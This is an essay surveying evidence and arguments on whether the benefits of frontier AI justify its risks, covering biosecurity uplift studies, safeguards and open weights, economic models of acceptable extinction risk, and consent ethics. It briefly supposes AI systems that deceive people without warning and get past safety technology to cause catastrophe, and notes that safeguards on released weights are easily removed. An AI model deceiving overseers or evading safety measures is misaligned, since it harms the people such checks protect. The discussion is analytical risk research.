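Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain the gap (P = 0.059). More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

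This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to find. The models they used lacked the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much AI helps, not how well such filters work.

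A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that the AI models gave bad advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. But many had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate for the hands-on work to as much as 41%. Those 29 may have been more able than the other participants, so the figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several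 of the earlier models' mistakes.

Novices gained much more from AI when all the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people without relevant experience. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use, despite the models' safeguards. This gives little support for filtering, although such information ranges from ordinary virology to matters of real concern, and companies have since changed their safeguards.

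These studies leave hands-on skill as the main remaining obstacle. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026), warns against relying on it and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The evidence from the Hong trial is mixed. Beginners found assembling DNA and producing the virus harder than experts had expected, but growing cells easier. Part of the difficulty in 2025 came from the AI's mistakes. That part shrinks as general models improve, but the same improvement also helps a student who wants to make a gene therapy.

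Harm can also come from people with good intentions, whom filters aren't meant to stop. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, predicts that AI will increase how much biological work is done and how many people do it. Most of that work will be useful, but it could also lead to more laboratory accidents, especially among hobbyists and in poorly equipped laboratories. Better training and equipment would reduce this risk. Having AI systems refuse to answer questions would reduce it only by reducing the useful work as well.

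### Where companies draw the line

AI companies decide how strictly to protect a model partly by testing it against thresholds for biological risk. Zhang and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Companies generally rate help with a new kind of weapon at a higher level of danger than help with a known one.

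A company can filter requests about known weapons without blocking most medical requests, because it knows roughly what to look for. New weapons are harder to separate from new medicines. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which a model has to invent methods for predicting things such as protein stability. OpenAI scores the methods separately for accuracy and novelty. It runs the test partly because scientific creativity might be "a gateway to threat-relevant avenues of research", but a laboratory looking for new drugs would want a model with the highest possible score.

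Outsiders also find it hard to tell how close a model is to a threshold. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* criticises companies for using different methods, baselines and formats, which makes their results hard to compare. It also says that companies have paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which give approved users a version with different safeguards. These programmes are a sensible way to let medical researchers do work that a filter would block, but companies must then judge people instead of requests, and an approved user can be careless or lose a password.

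### How long access controls can work

A company can filter requests only while it controls the model. Once developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and removing the safeguards is often cheap. In late 2026, the best downloadable general models were only months behind the best closed ones. Unless that changes, filtering requests to a closed model only delays a danger until downloadable models catch up.

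Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and downloadable models match it nine months later. The closed model's filters protect people until October. If DNA manufacturers need 18 months to improve their screening and start only when the ability appears, people will have neither protection for nine months. Starting nine months earlier would close the gap, as would a longer lag before downloadable models catch up. Anthropic used this kind of interval when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first.

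The lag gives less protection in biology, because developers typically publish specialised tools straight away and coding agents can rebuild some of the tools they withhold. But someone who downloads a model still needs equipment and materials, which governments can control for longer than files, as they have done with uranium.

### Does safety research need the danger?

Many safety researchers argue that they have to work with frontier models because some faults appear only in capable systems. Other faults get worse with capability. Sycophancy did in Ren and colleagues' sample, so someone who studied only weak models would have underestimated the problem. Capable systems can also help with the research. On this view, halting frontier work would stop some of the research that might make later systems safe, so even the benefits of safety research would require accepting the dangers of frontier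 work.

Nielsen replies that making AI systems obedient also makes them easier to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed this technique largely to align AI with human wishes, and it arguably made chatbots useful enough to succeed commercially. The money then paid for more capable systems. Nielsen accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, but thinks companies will pay for it anyway, while work to stop dangerous technologies from spreading is underfunded.

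The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest two other ways safety work could backfire. First, as long as systems seem safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, until some system exceeds what the safety methods can handle. Second, preventing accidents removes the warnings that might persuade the world to ban dangerous research. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

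Safety research could raise or lower the overall risk, depending on the size of each effect. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a ban in time and, without one, a 30% chance that alignment succeeds. If humanity survives only in these two ways, the risk of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If safety research raises the chance that alignment succeeds to 40% but lowers the chance of a ban to 30%, the risk is still 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If it lowers the chance of a ban only to 38%, the risk falls to about 37%. Nobody has measured either effect, and we can't tell from the story of the city which is larger.

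Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let accidents happen for the sake of a ban that may never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, and that a system able to deceive people might give no warning before it was too late. These are good reasons to keep preventing accidents, but they do not address the complaint that some safety work speeds up AI. That complaint is a reason to choose safety work carefully.

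Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour work on making systems robust, on controlling AI that may be misaligned, and above all on good governance, because they think it can also reduce the risk of misuse. Ren and colleagues want new safety tests to report how closely their scores track general capability. A funder could use that figure to avoid paying for ordinary capability research under another name, but not to identify a method that makes a dangerous system easier to sell without changing its capability.

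## How much risk would the benefits outweigh?

If people cannot have all the benefits of frontier AI without its dangers, they have to weigh one against the other, as premise 2 requires. Defenders of the strictest precautionary rules reject any such calculation. Bostrom measured both benefits and dangers in years of life for people now alive. Economists also count income, and some count later generations, so they need a common scale to compare greater wealth with extinction. In their models, the acceptable risk of extinction can be less than 2% or more than 90%, depending on the assumptions. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about how much a very large income would benefit people and whether AI would also lengthen their lives.

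### What a year of science is worth

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether the world would be better off with one more year of scientific progress. He focuses on biology and worries that future discoveries will let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He leaves AI aside partly because companies drive its progress, while universities still make most of the fundamental advances in the life sciences.

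Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year and then resumes. The pause leaves people with somewhat lower incomes and worse health. It also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when engineered pandemics raise everyone's yearly risk of death. In his main model, the perils last until something else transforms the world, such as very advanced AI. He gives such a transformation a 2% chance each year, whether or not science pauses, so starting the perils a year later means one less year of danger.

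Clancy measures welfare by the logarithm of income, so a 1% rise benefits rich and poor people equally. On this scale, a 1% rise adds about 0.01 to a person's welfare each year, and a year of healthy life is worth 2. He estimates that a year of science raises all later incomes by 0.25%, which improves each year of life by 0.0025/2, or 0.125%. Life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. He credits science with 56% of that rise, which adds another 0.26%.

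To illustrate the trade-off, he imagines a parent who can delay the perils by a year. The child would otherwise face an extra risk of death *d* in that year, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. Two lives are therefore at stake, but only the grandchild gains from the science, because discoveries take decades to spread. The costs and benefits are equal when

2*d* = 0.125% + 0.26%, so *d* ≈ 0.19%.

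In Clancy's fuller model, research takes 74 years to reach the average person, and the break-even risk is about 0.13% a year. That is roughly the share of the world's population that died because of COVID-19 in 2021.

### Two groups of forecasters

Clancy estimates the actual danger using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) exchanged arguments for weeks and then revised their forecasts. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the pandemic questions, and Clancy converted their median answers into yearly rates.

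| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Return on a dollar of science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the long-run future at which a pause becomes better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

A return of 68 means that a dollar spent on science does as much good as giving a dollar each to 68 people who earn $50,000 a year. Without perils, the return would be 69. Even under the experts' forecast, science is well worth its dangers if the worst outcome is a pandemic that humanity survives. The return is more certain to be positive than to be near 68. In a simpler model of health from the same report, the return without perils is 331, because the health gains compound for centuries.

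The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The last row of the table measures the future in years of the whole world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year, or 11 days. An extra year of peril puts the entire long-run future at a risk of 1 in 625,000. The gain and the loss are equal if that future is worth

0.03 × 625,000 ≈ 19,000 years.

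Many people would hesitate to value the rest of human history that highly. But with the experts' figures, the threshold is only 95 years, and hardly anyone would think that value too high.

Clancy gives three reasons for trusting the superforecasters more. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Those most worried about AI also gave higher odds of disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes (0.14% by 2100, against 0.01% among the least worried), which suggests general pessimism. And when an earlier study asked specialists about biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one happened. This last reason is very weak evidence, because even if the true expected number was 2.75, there would be one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

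He ends up with a 1-in-4 chance that the experts are right. Even if they are, he gives a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and a 50% chance that faster science would end the danger sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate aims.

Clancy concedes that a 6% chance can still decide the matter if enough is at stake. Six per cent of the experts' 1 in 4,375 is about 1 in 70,000, so by the same arithmetic as before, a pause would be better if the long-run future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. This calculation leaves out the chance that faster science makes extinction less likely, which could reverse the conclusion. Clancy declines to do this kind of calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical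 experience. That is reasonable, but it means his recommendation rests more on judgement than on the model.

When Clancy posted a summary online, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, readers objected to discounting the far future at a constant rate. At 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about one 23,000th of a life today. Clancy's defenders replied that nobody can predict what today's choices will do over such a period. That is true of most choices but not of extinction, which we can be quite sure would leave nobody alive in 1,000 years. The dispute matters because the experts' threshold of 95 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.4%. Anyone who accepts their forecast and uses a lower rate should prefer the pause.

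### What carries over to AI

Clancy's method applies to AI better than his numbers do. The benefits he counts arrive after 74 years, whereas companies sell AI models within months of training them. The danger also looks greater. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from the same tournament of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, that is about 1 in 2,500 a year. If the long-run future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss from an extra year at that risk is 0.4 years of present welfare. That is 13 times what Clancy thinks the world gains from a year of all its science.

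A year of AI progress could conceivably be worth that much. Amodei hopes for about ten years of biological progress in each calendar year, which would bring the gain close to the loss. But the comparison assumes that a year's delay removes a year of danger. If the danger comes from launching the first superintelligence, a delay only postpones it, unless people use the time to make the launch safer.

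### Ten per cent growth at one per cent risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) models the trade-off between AI's benefits and its risks. In the simplest version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the long-run American rate, but each year of using it carries a fixed risk that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off, and keeps the income level reached by then.

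To compare income with survival, Jones starts from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of around $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6%, and brings 10% growth. It is worth doing. But life becomes more valuable compared with extra income as people get richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth

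10% / 1% = 10 times yearly consumption.

If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as Clancy assumes, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, so people have to become e⁴ ≈ 55 times richer. At 10% growth, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving all of them is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%.

The best policy in this version is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the first year's loss is 12% and its gain only 10%, so society should switch the AI off at once. Jones says he made up both risks, and nobody can measure the risk of real systems precisely enough to tell the two figures apart.

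The value of life matters just as much. On Clancy's scale, a year of life is worth twice yearly income, not six times. With that value, running the AI for 30 years is worthwhile under Jones's formula even at a 2% yearly risk, which leaves about a 55% chance of survival. Two economists who agree on the growth, the danger and logarithmic utility could therefore still give opposite advice if they value life differently.

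### How fast extra income loses its value

Extra money does less good the more someone already has, but economists disagree about how quickly its value falls. They describe the speed by a number, γ (gamma). With the logarithm, γ is 1, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare however often it happens. If γ is 2, welfare in Jones's model is

7 − 1/*c*.

Today's average American income scores 6. Doubling that income raises the score to 6.5 and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, but no income is high enough to bring it to 7.

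The value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1. At a 1% yearly risk, society should stop the AI when this value reaches 10, which happens when consumption is only 57% higher than today. That means running the AI for 4.5 years instead of 40, and accepting a total risk of about 4% instead of 33%. If γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

Some economists think AI could make growth so fast that income becomes practically unlimited. If γ is 2, even infinite income would only raise welfare from 6 to 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, this gain would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 in 7. Jones assumes incomes would grow by 2% a year anyway, which halves the limit to 1 in 14, or about 7%.

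Everyday behaviour is little help in choosing between these assumptions. People with a γ of 1 should accept a risk of immediate death of up to about 10% to double their income permanently, and people with a γ of 2 should accept up to about 8%. The two groups would be hard to tell apart in a study of dangerous jobs. But the limits for a 55-fold increase are 40% and 14%. Hardly anyone faces such a choice, so economists have to extrapolate from much smaller gains. Jones prefers a γ above 1, partly because a γ of 1 would make infinite income worth any risk short of certain extinction. That is a good reason to reject the logarithm for enormous gains, but it doesn't tell us which higher γ to use.

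These figures are also American averages. With γ at 2, a year of life for someone who consumes half the American average is worth only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. A 2% yearly risk would be as bad for them as losing 5% of a year's consumption, so 10% growth would still be worth the risk to them, though not to the average American. Most people in the world are poorer than the average American, so a single figure for how much risk "society" should accept hides a conflict of interest.

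### Longer lives change the answer again

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. He also assumes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Value of extra income | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
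|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (γ just above 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When the value of extra income falls quickly, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even if AI did nothing for economic growth. Extra years don't lose their value as extra income does, because each one is another year of a good life. The trade is also like for like, since people accept a risk of death now in exchange for a lower risk of death later. The economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on the same hopes for medicine as Bostrom's.

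If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future pushes the acceptable risk in this model towards zero, because more future welfare is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. In Jones's simplest illustration, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so twice as many people are alive at any time. Someone who adds up everybody's welfare would then accept a 50% risk of extinction.

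This result depends on a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If waiting, for example for 50 years, could give later generations both the long lives and a safer start, taking a 50% risk now would be much worse for them. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further, but his model does not include that option. An online extension, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, does consider pauses. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code and, after correcting it, found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

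### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives a different reason to go slowly. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back, and the damage continues permanently. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists, so the safest sectors should switch first and the most dangerous ones last.

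They work through an example with a 20% chance that the flaw exists. If it does, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology are then stuck with it. The yearly damage in a stuck sector is between one and five times what the sector produces. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%. Their formula gives these results, provided no disaster has happened:

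| Years | Remaining chance of a flaw | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The better technology spreads more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth means faster-growing harm. At their discount rate of 4% a year, damage that grows at 2.6% adds up to about 71 times its first-year amount, and damage that grows at 3.8% adds up to 500 times. The benefits grow in the same way, but a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them.

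The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Where the possible damage is smaller than a sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. And because 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate, raising the discount rate to just 5% would reduce the 500 to 83.

A more serious limitation is that people in this model learn just as fast whether they use the technology or not. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that early use in a few sectors might speed up learning, which would favour small experiments over waiting. That seems right for harms that only become visible in use. Their model also covers adopting a technology but not inventing it, so it leaves out dangers that arise before release.

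Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax early use, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. The economist Joshua Gans finds that in many cases, making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets regulators wait for evidence, but it cannot deter a company from risking a disaster that would destroy the courts.

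### Does progress bring the end closer?

All these models compare a faster future with a slower one, but they differ in what they assume about how the future ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord argues that the value of progress depends heavily on this assumption. He imagines that every kind of progress, from medicine to morals, jumps ahead by one year and stays ahead.

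Suppose humanity has five years left, with a quality of life of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, which adds up to 60. If an asteroid will kill everyone on a fixed date, jumping ahead by one year of progress raises the total to 65 (11, 12, 13, 14 and 15), because people skip the worst year and gain a better one at the end. But if humanity will destroy itself with an invention it reaches after the fifth year of progress, jumping ahead also brings that invention forward by a year. People then skip the worst year without gaining a better one, and the total falls to 50 (11, 12, 13 and 14).

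Ord does not say which ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He argues that past improvement cannot settle the matter, because progress may have made lives better while also bringing humanity's end closer. He is right that economists often hide the problem by assuming an endless future, or by discounting the future so heavily that its end hardly counts.

Whether progress is worth advancing depends on how likely each ending is. In the example, jumping ahead gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 10 if it moves, so progress is worth advancing as long as the chance of a moving end is below one in three. If life in the last year would be ten times as good as now, that limit rises to nine in ten. The limit also depends on Jones's assumptions about income. With γ at 2, higher income alone can never raise welfare by more than a sixth, which puts the limit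 at one in seven.

Progress could also shorten a dangerous period. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that a richer society would spend more on safety, so faster growth might get it through the danger sooner, even if each year was riskier. Clancy finds some support for this in medicine. American funding for infectious-disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were related to COVID-19. But researchers could respond to those diseases because most of humanity survived them. The argument is weaker for a danger that humanity might not survive the first time, and it applies to AI only if faster progress speeds up safety work at least as much as capabilities.

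### How likely is a catastrophe?

The models require a probability as an input, and published estimates vary widely. Irving's estimate of about 50% for extinction is among the highest. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%. The tournament's estimate for extinction this century was roughly 3%.

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure in the published ranking of the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards in place, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic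 outcome above 5% for every risk.

The survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so these figures are not odds of extinction. About a million people die every six days, and $100 billion is roughly a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An expert could expect a very costly cyberattack and still think extinction almost impossible. The 24 risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some outcomes more than once. A government could use the survey to decide which dangers to prepare for first, but it should not put 21.5% into Jones's formula.

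The estimates that do concern extinction fall on both sides of Jones's limits. A 3% risk is acceptable for 10% growth if γ is 2, but not if it is 3. A 10% risk is too high for growth alone in both cases, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. A 50% risk is too high in every row of his table but the top one, and even there growth alone would not justify it. People who put the risk at 50% therefore cannot defend the research by pointing to prosperity, unless they expect almost limitless wealth and think additional wealth would lose little of its value as people got richer.

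Forecasts also estimate a slightly different risk from the one used in the models. Jones needs the risk of going ahead compared with not going ahead. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction this century may be assuming only an even chance that anyone builds superintelligence, in which case the risk of building it is 20%. Forecasters may also expect governments to step in before things go wrong, so their estimates would understate the risk if governments did nothing.

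The numbers are more useful for deciding how much to spend on safety, because that depends less on the overall level of risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk Jones gave at the International Monetary Fund (2025), lists a further paper of his on how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. The values in his earlier paper already imply a large sum. Americans' choices imply that preventing one death is worth around $10 million, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth about $100,000 to each person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or an eighth of average consumption. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of removing that point would still be worth $500 a year per person. Someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree to pay that, though they would still disagree about whether to build the system.

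## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Even if building superintelligence were worth the risk, someone would need the authority to accept that risk for everyone. The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can hear the odds and agree to the operation, but nobody has asked the world's population. Premise 4, that those who do the research are entitled to impose its risks on everyone else, therefore needs its own defence.

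Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it starts to rise. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release a new model, GPT-5.

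Häggström sees three differences between the taxi driver and Altman. The taxi passengers know the odds, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. AI could kill eight billion people instead of four people, although the possible good is also much greater. The driver also asks the passengers whether they accept the risk, while Altman doesn't ask the people he puts at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

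The point about stakes is the least convincing, because the potential benefits grow along with the risks. A passenger with 40 years to live would give up 1% of them, or 146 days, to save five minutes. That is a terrible trade even if everyone in the car agrees to it, and AI may offer a much better one. The comparison is more useful if one passenger is having a heart attack and saving five minutes might keep him alive. The jump could then be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask the other passengers.

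AI executives have acknowledged the danger. Häggström notes that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Amodei has put the risk at 10% to 25%. Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Other people would accept more or less risk, but a single launch would impose one person's limit on everyone.

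### What would count as agreement

In medicine, informed consent gives every patient a veto. Häggström accepts that no large project could go ahead if eight billion people each had one. He asks instead for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead*, he suggests that the minimum should be the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population".

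Even if 60% of the world accepted the risk, about 3.2 billion people would not have. Democracies let majorities impose some risks on minorities, for example by building nuclear power stations, but they usually keep those risks very small. Children, who have the most years to lose, would have no vote.

There is also no world electorate. Pollsters can reach much of the world, and Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults outside the United States. But people who answer a pollster do not think they are authorising anything. Their answers also depend on where they live and which use of AI they have in mind, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country experiment on AI in workplaces, policing and war. A single yes or no from the whole world would hide these differences.

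National elections are a more realistic route, but according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the public ranks AI low among political issues even though it broadly favours strong regulation, and this leaves the decisions to officials and lobbyists. That may be changing, as just over a third of the more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration (GZERO Media, 2026).

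Voters would also need to know what they were agreeing to. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has succeeded, but superintelligence has no track record, and experts disagree widely about the risk. This need not rule out informed consent. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug can give it without reliable odds, as long as the doctors are honest about what they don't know.

Asking only people who have already taken an interest would be a mistake. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60% before the event. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. Governments could instead choose a few hundred people by lot and let them question experts on both sides for several weeks. Their verdict would be good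 evidence of what informed people would accept, though everyone else would still not have consented.

### When one person may put another at risk

People impose small risks on one another all the time without asking. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) tries to explain when this is acceptable. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and looks for what could override it.

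Hansson thinks a greater total benefit is not enough to justify putting someone at risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. The managers can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him.

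Requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict, since a stranger's driving does me no good and might kill me. But I may drive too, and we both gain from a system that lets people drive. Hansson extends this idea to the whole of society and adds a condition of fairness, because otherwise a lower class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society. His final rule allows a risk to a person only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

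Extinction would kill everyone, so nobody would bear the harm alone, as the repairman does. Frontier AI is harder to justify under the rest of Hansson's rule. Most adults can drive, but only a few companies can train a frontier model, so the power to impose this risk is not mutual. The developers could reply that everyone will share in the benefits, but under Hansson's rule they would have to show that each person is better off overall and gets a fair share.

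### A good bet for each person

Contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also considers people one at a time. It holds that an action is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject for reasons of their own. On this view, small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's death, so a doctor should save one life before curing any number of headaches.

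Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, applies the theory to uncertain harms. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out and then criticises Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless the government gives them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.
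- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but will certainly fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

Let a healthy life score 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For any one child, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth

0.999 × 10 = 9.99.

Frick would choose Vaccine 2, even though about 1,000 children would probably die. The government could honestly tell every family that it did what was best for their child, given what anyone knew. It could not say this to the 1,000 families whose children Vaccine 3 would not protect. Frick's approach is called *ex ante* because it judges complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known. *Ex post* contractualists, who judge complaints by how people end up, would choose Vaccine 1 because Vaccine 2 would almost certainly leave some child dead.

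Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a computer fault destroys the list of children whom Vaccine 3 cannot help. As far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, so Frick's approach allows Vaccine 3. Yet the same 1,000 children would still die, and it is hard to see why losing their names should make the vaccine acceptable. The philosopher Suikkanen proposes a middle view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

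Frick's approach seems to favour building superintelligence if the only alternative is never building it. On Bostrom's assumption that a successful launch gives everyone another 1,400 years, a 20% risk of extinction still leaves each person with an average of 1,120 years, far more than anybody has now. But people could also wait, which is better for some and worse for others. Suppose the risk is 20% today and 5% in ten years. The table gives the expected remaining years of someone who would otherwise live exactly 8 more years and someone who would otherwise live 60.

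| If a successful launch | Person | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone 1,400 more years | Old | 1,120 | 8 |
| | Young | 1,120 | 1,340 |
| Adds 10 years to each life | Old | 14.4 | 8 |
| | Young | 56 | 67 |

No date is best for both the old person and the young person, so contractualists would choose the date that leaves the weaker complaint. If they measure complaints in expected years lost, the old person's is much stronger when the medical benefit is 1,400 years of life (1,112 years lost against 220). When the benefit is ten extra years, the young person's is stronger (11 against 6.4). The complaints are equal at about 17 extra years. A contractualist could therefore support speed, but only if they were confident of a large medical benefit.

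A large chance of a longer life is a good answer to someone who complains of being sacrificed for others, but not to someone who complains that nobody asked them. Frick's example concerns children, for whom adults have to decide, but a competent adult may refuse even a very good bet. Contractualism also gives the end of humanity no weight beyond the deaths of the people in it, because it counts only individual complaints.

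### Who collects the gains

The table assumes that everyone gets the treatment, but the first people to get it may be those who can pay. Suppose a launch carries a 5% risk of extinction and leads to a treatment that adds 20 years of life. Someone with 40 years left loses two expected years to the risk. To break even, that person needs about a 10.5% chance of getting the treatment, because

0.95 × 0.105 × 20 ≈ 2.

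People in countries where fewer than one in ten could get treatment would be worse off on average. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The owners of AI companies run the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but they collect profits as well as any medical benefits. Governments could distribute the benefits more fairly by taxing those profits and guaranteeing access to treatment.

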